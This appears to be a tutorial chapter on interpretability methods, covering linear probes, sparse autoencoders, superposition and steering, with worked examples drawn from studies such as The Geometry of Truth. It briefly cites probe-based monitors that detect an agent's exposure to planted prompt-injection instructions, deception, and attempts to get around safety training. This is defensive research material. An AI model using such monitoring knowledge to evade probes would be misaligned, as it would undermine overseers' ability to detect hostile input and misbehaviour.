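# Sparse autoencoders and linear probes: finding and steering features in language model activations

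## Activations, features and directions

A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists repeatedly, and predicts the next piece of text. Training sets the model's weights automatically, and the numbers it computes from text have no labels. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent.

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two standard tools for finding concepts in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept from the activations, such as whether a sentence is true or whether it is in French. An SAE is a small neural network trained without labels to break the activations up into many candidate concepts, most of which are absent from any given text. Both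 tools can also help with steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs in order to change its output. Both rely on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. This hypothesis has been very useful, but it has known exceptions.

### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train." through Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight transformer from Meta. The model first splits the sentence into eight tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers, and passes these vectors through 32 layers.

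Each layer does two things. Its attention heads compute an update for each token from the vectors at that token and at all earlier ones, which is how information gets from one word to another. Its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then computes a second update from the vector at the current token alone. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

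*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the now standard description of this running vector as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the starting vector plus all the updates so far. It is also the only channel between layers and between token positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

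An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. The sentence's six words and two punctuation marks therefore produce 256 activations, or about a million numbers. The choice of which activation to read matters because attention only uses the current and earlier tokens. The activation at "Monday" cannot reflect anything about the train, while the one at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. Gupta and colleagues used this when they altered the activation at "Monday" in layer 2 and measured the effect at the full stop in layer 28.

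### Features and neurons

Researchers hope to find features in activations, but the word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first was any function of the input, but this would count "cat plus car" as much as "cat". The second was any property that humans understand, but a model that predicts how proteins fold may well rely on chemical structure that no human has noticed. They leaned towards the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. As a working definition, a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents internally. Whether a given probe or SAE has found one has to be tested by experiment.

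Early interpretability work looked for features in single neurons, each of which is one entry in one of the model's internal vectors. It followed the old neuroscience doctrine that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In large language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare, although some researchers argued in 2026 that neurons can be interpreted well enough without SAEs.

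Neurons can respond to more than one feature simply because the features don't line up with the axes. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, with one neuron per axis, each neuron responds to one feature. If both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, though the features are still at right angles and no information is lost. In the residual stream, nothing ties features to the axes, since one could rotate every vector, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and have exactly the same model. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons, but polysemantic neurons occur there too.

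The leading explanation for neurons that respond to a mix of features is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. However, mixed neurons do not prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own, in which random starting weights and regularisation were enough to leave neurons mixed.

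### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that many features correspond to directions whose strengths add up. In symbols, the activation h for an input x is roughly

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + f₃(x)·w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and f₁(x) is a number for how strongly the feature is present. Working out that a text is in French may take all sorts of complicated processing. Only the last step, writing the answer into the vector, has to be linear. The best-known evidence is older than transformers: in word vectors, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues also gave a reason to expect the pattern. Each neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum can pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

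That weighted sum is a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) pointed out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the argument treats two claims as one: that features add up as directions (linear representation), and that a dot product recovers each feature's strength (linear accessibility). The second claim does not follow from the first.

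Even where both hold, the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction along which the model writes it. Suppose the model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A happy text that doesn't mention cats then has activation (1, 1), whose dot product with (1, 0) is 1, a false alarm for "cat". Reading along (1, −1) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Since steering has to write a feature and a probe only has to read it, a good probe direction is not necessarily a good steering direction.

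### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for two directions at right angles. To store three features in it, the best one can do is to spread their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5, so when one feature is active at strength 1, interference makes the reading along either of the others −0.5 instead of 0. If feature strengths are never negative, passing each reading through a ReLU corrects this error. A ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

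| Active features | Activation | Readings along w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, recovery is exact. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish these two cases, as Shi and colleagues note in their version of this example.

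How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then exactly one is active on about 294 tokens in 10,000, and two or more on about 3. Storing a third feature therefore causes an occasional error. If each were active on half of all tokens, two or more would coincide half the time, and the scheme would work poorly.

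Networks can learn this tradeoff through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real language models.

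Shi and colleagues show why the ReLU matters using the smallest possible case, two yes-or-no features at opposite ends of a single line. With a ReLU, the error becomes negligible as the features get rarer, but the best purely linear readout captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor linear fit therefore does not prove that the information is missing.

Real features also tend to occur in groups, which disrupts the regular geometry. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar small network on the 10,000 most frequent words of a Wikipedia corpus (minus the most common function words), recording only which words occurred together in a stretch of text. Overlap between features often helped the network. "December" and "Christmas" pointed in similar directions, and the presence of one made the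 reconstruction of the other more accurate. Related words formed clusters, and the months of the year formed a circle. The effect was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. Superposition in a language model probably looks more like this than like a set of evenly spread directions.

### How many features fit

Storing three features in two dimensions is a modest gain. The gain is much larger in high dimensions, where an enormous number of directions can be almost at right angles to each other. Garg and colleagues worked out limits on how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features if one fixed dot product per feature must recover every value to within an error ε. They assumed that at most k features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1.

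They proved that, for a fixed error ε, a d of order k² log m is enough, and that a d of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k), which is nearly as large, is necessary. The upper bound comes from choosing m directions at random. Once d reaches the order of k² log m / ε², every pair overlaps by less than ε/k, so k active features together can disturb a reading by less than ε. The lower bound was harder to prove because the reading directions may differ from the writing directions. The proof combines a result about matrices that are close to the identity with Turán's theorem from graph theory to show that, with too few dimensions, there must be some feature whose reading is pushed the same way by many others.

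The number of dimensions required is proportional to the logarithm of m, the number of features, and to the square of k, the number active at once. Squaring m therefore doubles the required dimensions, while doubling k quadruples them. With the constants in the proof, a width of 4,096 is enough for a million features if at most four are active at once and an error of just under 0.5 is tolerable. With ten active, the same construction needs about 22,700 dimensions.

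Non-linear decoding can work with far fewer dimensions than linear decoding. Classical results in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that d only needs to be of order k log(m/k), but the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each input. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the dot product does not reduce the required d by as much.

These theorems describe what well-chosen directions can do in the worst case. They remove one objection to the linear representation hypothesis, that a few thousand dimensions could not hold all the concepts a language model seems to use. They do not prove that training finds such directions. On typical text, a model may need fewer dimensions than in the worst case, because interference of opposite signs partly cancels.

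### Features that need more than one direction

Some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order, and the months of the year in the same way. To rule out pairs of separate one-dimensional features, they required that no rotation split the feature into statistically independent parts (such as latitude and longitude) or into parts that are never active together (such as breeds of dog). The circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a plane and adds to the rest of the activation like any other feature.

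They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day.

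Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the same circles in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model calculates its answers with the mechanism it uses for ordinary addition rather than by moving around the circles. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The circle holds the input and, in late layers, the answer.

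Positions between two days on the circle also seem to have no meaning. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. On this evidence, the weekday feature is better described as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring.

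### Starting from a concept or from the activations

Assuming features are mostly directions, with some planes among them, researchers can look for them with probes or SAEs. Sharkey and colleagues describe the difference as finding components for given roles (probes) versus finding roles for given components (SAEs). To probe for weekdays, for example, a researcher gathers sentences about each weekday, labels them, and trains a classifier to find the direction or plane that separates them. A probe cannot find a concept that nobody thought to label. To train an SAE, the researcher supplies many unlabeled activations, and training produces thousands of latents, each with its own direction.

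Engels and colleagues first found the weekday circle by grouping similar SAE directions, without giving the SAE any information about days, and later trained a labelled probe for the same circle. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, edits based on the labelled probe shifted the model's answers somewhat more than edits based on the plane from the SAE. When they reused both in layer 6, the labelled probe had almost no effect, but the plane from the SAE still worked. The SAE method produced only a cluster of directions, though, and people had to look at the plots to recognize it as the days of the week.

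## Training a linear probe

Training a linear probe takes six steps: define a concept, write labelled examples, choose a layer and a token, store the activations at that position, fit a direction to them, and set a threshold using held-out examples. Fitting is quick and well understood, but writing the examples and choosing the layer and token take more judgement. The choice of fitting method also matters more than one might expect.

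### Origin in image classifiers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a way to look inside networks that classify images. They left the trained network as it was and fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations h of each layer:

class probabilities = softmax(W·h + b)

A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is a layer's activations, W and b are the probe's own weights and offsets, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. "Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points, since a probe measures a layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 31%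 after the last.

A linear probe can become more accurate at deeper layers, even though each layer works only from the previous layer's output and cannot add information about the photograph. The probe measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information, which can improve even as the total amount shrinks. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion beside a page of hexadecimal code. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

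Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. However, a probe with too many input features can fit even random labels, which makes its score on the training data meaningless.

### The concept and its examples

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, so in practice the examples define the concept. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) restricts "truth" to whether a plain factual statement is true. It leaves out correct answers to questions, sincerity, and compliance with requests to answer wrongly (probes for deception need different data). The paper acknowledges that even these simple statements cannot separate "true" from "widely believed".

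The dataset should have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. The two classes should also differ only in the concept. For statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China", Marks and Tegmark sampled the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

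The two examples in a minimal pair share every word except the ones that decide the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, paired "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps". They built their own data because many public safety datasets were too easy. On several of these, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B scored almost perfectly after training on 32 labelled examples, and the words alone were often enough to predict the label.

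The two sentences in a pair should both go in the training set or both go in the test set. Suppose the true sentence about Darnell is in the training set and the false one is in the test set. A probe that has only memorised "Darnell means true" will then get the test sentence wrong, and accuracy can fall below 50%.

The number of labeled examples a probe needs depends heavily on the model. Wu and Wei trained probes on seven sizes of Qwen2.5 using between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, where AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On true and false statements, the probe on the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best score, while the probe on the largest (72 billion) needed about 240. With a million labels, the error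 was 0.18 for the smallest model and 0.056 for the largest. These figures are for a probe that reads every layer and token; a probe on a single token approached its best score with fewer labels.

### Layer, token and storage

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the natural place to read a property of a whole text, but the choice between a statement's final word and its full stop can matter. When Marks and Tegmark read the final word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, putting true and false sentences about China together. To predict what a model is about to do, researchers usually read the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer.

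Middle layers are usually the best place to start. Early layers have combined little information across words, and the last ones increasingly reflect the next token. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best depth was between 50% and 70% of the way through Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fixed a depth of 44% in advance for three models. When they later tested ten depths, the AUROC at their chosen depth was within 0.004 of the best, averaged over three concepts.

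One exception is *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had read text containing planted instructions and found that the best layer in Qwen3.5-9B came very early. It is therefore safer to train one probe per layer and compare them. Because the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly luck, this requires three separate sets of examples, one to fit the probes, one to pick the layer, and one to measure the score to report.

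Activations take up little storage space. Saving them for one token in each of 1,496 short statements takes about 25 megabytes for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at four bytes per number, and less than 800 megabytes for all 32 layers. Researchers can run the model once on each statement and then fit as many probes as they like to the saved activations.

### Three ways to fit a direction

Every linear probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation, w is the probe's direction and b is an offset. Training methods differ in how they choose w.

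Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and searches for the w and b that minimise

average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

The first term penalises confident mistakes. The second, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, a probe with more inputs than examples can almost always separate its training data perfectly, whatever the labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) faced this problem with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples. It used L2 regularisation, chose λ without looking at the test examples, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels to see how high a probe could score by chance.

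A difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, needs no search at all:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. It ignores how much the activations vary within each class. The corrected version takes this into account:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each entry of the activation varies, and how the entries vary together, among examples with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions where examples of the same class differ a lot. This formula is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936.

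For Llama-3.1-8B, Σ has 4,096 rows and columns, and it has no inverse when there are fewer than 4,096 examples. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives nearly the direction of the plain difference, μ₊ − μ₋, and a small λ gives nearly the full correction. In all six combinations of model and concept they tested, the probe worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension.

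Logistic regression is closely related to the difference-in-means methods, because its penalty affects how far it corrects for covariance. Marks and Tegmark proved that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the difference in class means corrected for covariance. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) points out that with a very strong penalty, it finds the uncorrected difference instead. A strong penalty keeps w so small that every predicted probability is close to one half. Each example then has about the same weight in the gradient, with opposite signs for positives and negatives, so on balanced, centred data w ≈ (μ₊ − μ₋)/(4λ).

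### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two entries. Positive examples average (1, 1) and negative ones average (−1, −1). Within each class, the first entry has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The plain difference between the means is (2, 2), and the correction divides each entry by its variance, giving (0.5, 2).

If the scores within each class follow a normal distribution, AUROC depends only on d′, the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. The difference between a positive example's score and a negative example's score has a standard deviation √2 times larger, because both scores vary, so AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

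| Direction | Gap between average scores | Standard deviation | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First entry only, (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Second entry only, (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| Plain difference, (2, 2) | 8 | 4.47 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| Corrected, (0.5, 2) | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.94 |

The plain difference weights both entries equally because they shift by the same amount between the classes, even though the first is much noisier. As a result, it does worse than ignoring the first entry. The corrected direction still uses the first entry, but at a quarter of the weight.

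Correlated entries make the correction more important. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", if happiness varies independently of cats, the difference of means is (1, 0), the direction for writing "cat". But happiness spreads both classes along (1, 1), so the correction tilts the probe towards (1, −1), the better direction for reading "cat". The probe gets very close to this direction when there is little other noise.

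Marks and Tegmark used a scenario like this to criticise logistic regression, which also finds the tilted direction. That direction classifies this data better, but it is a poor estimate of how the model represents the concept.

### Choosing a threshold

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. To flag an example, a probe also needs a threshold. The simplest choice is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores. In the worked example this midpoint is 0, and using it with the corrected direction classifies 87% of each class correctly.

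That threshold suits data in which half the examples are positive. If only 100 texts in 10,000 are positive, the same probe catches 87 of them and raises about 1,300 false alarms. Raising the threshold from 0 to 2.7 cuts the false alarms to about 100, but the probe then catches only 46 positives. Its AUROC is 0.94 in both cases. The right threshold depends on how common the concept is and how harmful each type of mistake is, so it should be set using held-out examples that resemble the texts the probe will be used on.

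Marks and Tegmark avoided this issue by centring their activations and using no offset, which is reasonable for a study of directions. Accuracy measured this way does not show whether one fixed threshold would work on new kinds of text.

### *The Geometry of Truth*

Marks and Tegmark's study has become the standard teaching example for linear probes, and at least one introductory course has students replicate it. Earlier truth probes had failed on simple variations, such as sentences containing "not", possibly because they had detected something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark tested this using simple statements and LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

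The main datasets contained 1,496 statements about which country a city is in, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, 1,980 of the form "x is larger than y", and 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". Other datasets contained city and Spanish statements negated with "not", and pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or". Three messier datasets came from earlier work.

They also wanted to separate truth from likelihood. The most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. For LLaMA-2-70B, truth and probability correlated at 0.85 on the city statements and −0.63 on their negations. They therefore included a dataset of 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely.

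In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark chose where to probe by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. They gave the model some labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a prompt that had "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement, and those at the end of the prompt, where the answer was forming. They probed the end of the statement, which for the 13-billion-parameter model meant the full stop at layer 15.

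Plotted along the two directions in which they varied most, these activations formed separate clusters for true and false statements, but the direction separating the clusters sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same one. A simple explanation for the smaller model is that the direction tracked the first number minus the second, which is positive for true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark did find that an earlier LLaMA model represents the sizes of numbers linearly.

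This matters for transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one dataset works on another. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, probably because number size can't predict truth when both kinds of comparison are present. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on the two kinds of number comparison classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of fitting method, which is hard to explain by anything specific to numbers. Transfer was worse in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the difference of means also did worse than logistic regression. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

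Finally, they tested whether moving activations along a probe's direction changed the model's answers about Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that adding it gave the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. They then measured how much this closed the normal gap between the model's answers to true and false statements. A result of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model called false statements true as confidently as it normally did true ones.

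| Training data | Fit | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
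| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of 16 cases across all four factual training sets, including the number comparisons. Its advantage was large in the 13-billion-parameter model and mostly small in the 70-billion-parameter one.

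Some of that advantage may come from the scaling rule. If a direction is at an angle to the difference of means, the rule multiplies the length of its push by the cosine of that angle. In the worked example, the push would have length 2.4 along the corrected direction and 2.8 along the plain difference. However, Sadeghi and Becker later compared directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, and the best direction for steering was still closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was.

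In the last row of the table, a difference-of-means direction from text with no facts in it changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark suggested that this was because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, but they listed the result as an open question. A direction can therefore change a model's answers about truth without being a truth direction.

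### When the plain difference classifies worse

Marks and Tegmark described mass-mean probes as about as accurate as logistic regression, but they used two formulas for them. They used the corrected direction on held-out statements from the training dataset and the plain difference on other datasets. Using the plain difference throughout may give much worse results.

This seems to be what happened in the *Tutorial* for the lmprobe package, which repeats part of the study on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Logistic regression classified 95.6% of held-out city statements correctly, compared with only about 70% for the mass-mean probe. The model is also far smaller than any that Marks and Tegmark used, and the plain difference of means had already done relatively badly on their smallest model.

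The same pattern appears in larger models. Sadeghi and Becker tested probes for truthfulness and for positive reviews on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the developer's instruction or the user's when the two conflicted.

| Study | Measure | Plain difference | Corrected difference | Logistic regression |
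|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | AUROC | 0.60–0.89 | 0.96–0.98 | not tested |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| lmprobe *Tutorial* | Accuracy | about 0.70 | not reported | 0.956 |

In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study, a classifier that used only the type and style of the instructions reached 0.80, so the plain difference added almost nothing. The three probes also pointed in very different directions. The plain and corrected differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.02, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Two accurate probes for the same concept can therefore have very different directions.

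The plain difference tends to hold up better than logistic regression when the data changes. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* moved probes from one language model to another, and the plain difference won on four of five tasks, one of them narrowly, and tied on the fifth. Weakly regularised probes put large weights on directions that hardly vary in the original model, and these weights transferred poorly. Choosing the penalty by accuracy on the original model made this worse, because the penalty that worked best there was too weak for transfer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found only small gaps between the two methods on most styles of medical text, but on one unfamiliar style the plain difference was better in all four models.

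The plain difference in means is also more stable than logistic regression when data is scarce. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split a dataset's topics into halves and fitted a direction to each half. For English text in one model, the two difference-in-means directions agreed at 0.86 on average, and the two logistic regression directions at 0.52. For Yoruba, the figures were 0.11 and about zero, so neither method gave a reliable direction.

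The evidence favours logistic regression or the corrected difference for classifying more data of the same kind. The plain difference is worth trying when the data will change or when the goal is to estimate the direction the model uses. Fitting both kinds of probe takes very little compute.

### Combining many tokens

So far, each probe has read a single token. In a long conversation, the evidence may lie in a few words in the middle, and the activations at the last token may not reflect it. A probe can instead score every token and combine the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) lists several ways to combine them, including the average, the maximum and the highest average over a sliding window.

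Suppose one token in a hundred scores 5 and the others score 0. The average is 0.05, which is easy to miss, while the maximum is 5. But a single false alarm can also raise the maximum, and longer texts have more chances to produce one. Unlike taking the maximum, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring once, because the score is linear.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It has two directions, q and v, and works in two steps:

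weight of token j = exp(q·hⱼ) / sum of exp(q·hₖ) over all tokens k

score = sum over all tokens j of (weight of token j)·(v·hⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is an average. Training can then move q towards activations where the concept tends to show up. A probe with several heads has several pairs of q and v and adds their scores. Because the weights depend on the activations, the combined score is no longer a linear function of the activations, although each v is still a linear probe.

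Attention probes require little enough compute to run while a model generates text, because the score is one sum divided by another and each new token only requires updating both sums. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes an algorithm for these updates. Its probes also pass the activations through a small neural network first.

EleutherAI, an open AI research group, compared last-token, average and attention probes in 2025. It used two small Gemma models, three layers of each, and two collections of datasets. One collection covered tasks such as classifying news articles, bank queries and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The other came from an earlier study of individual neurons. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the data, chose its regularisation by cross-validation and tested it on the rest.

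Average probes generally beat last-token probes on the first collection and lost to them on the second. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat average probes on the first collection, but those with one head had mixed results. On the second, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. EleutherAI's version also learns a preference for early or late tokens, and an extreme preference for late ones turns it into a last-token probe. It could in principle have matched the simpler probe, but training did not reliably produce that solution. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes are mostly comparable to whichever simple probe suits the dataset.

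McKenzie and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about attention probes, finding that they did at least as well as every alternative and that last-token probes did worst. They used different data and training settings. Sadeghi and Becker found that using the last token beat taking the maximum over tokens for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tested. No single way of combining tokens is always best, so the method is best chosen in the same held-out comparison as the layer.

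The number of labels affects this choice too. Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe with one that reads every layer at every token and takes the maximum of its smoothed scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the larger probe has 100,352. On true and false statements in Qwen2.5-32B, the larger probe was better only with more than about 9,100 labels.

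## Testing what a linear probe has learned

A high score on held-out examples shows that a linear classifier can predict the labels from the activations. Three further claims each need their own test: that the model itself computed the information, that the probe detects the intended concept, and that the model uses the information to produce its answer.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The information is present because the model computed it | Compare the probe with one trained on random labels, one trained on an untrained model, and a classifier that sees only the text |
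| The probe reads the intended concept | Try it on new kinds of data, where the concept no longer goes together with its usual correlates |
| The model uses the information | Remove the direction from the activations and check whether the output changes |

### Random labels

A probe can score well by memorising its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes for parts of speech did this in ELMo, an early language model. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Cat" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have represented these made-up tags, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called this a control task and defined

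selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is one of the main arguments for keeping probes linear. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

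Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity was easier to access there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A poor score on such a task might only show that the probe is bad at memorising.

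Researchers can design a control around the shortcut a probe seems most likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so their predictions relied on more than position.

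### Untrained models and text-only classifiers

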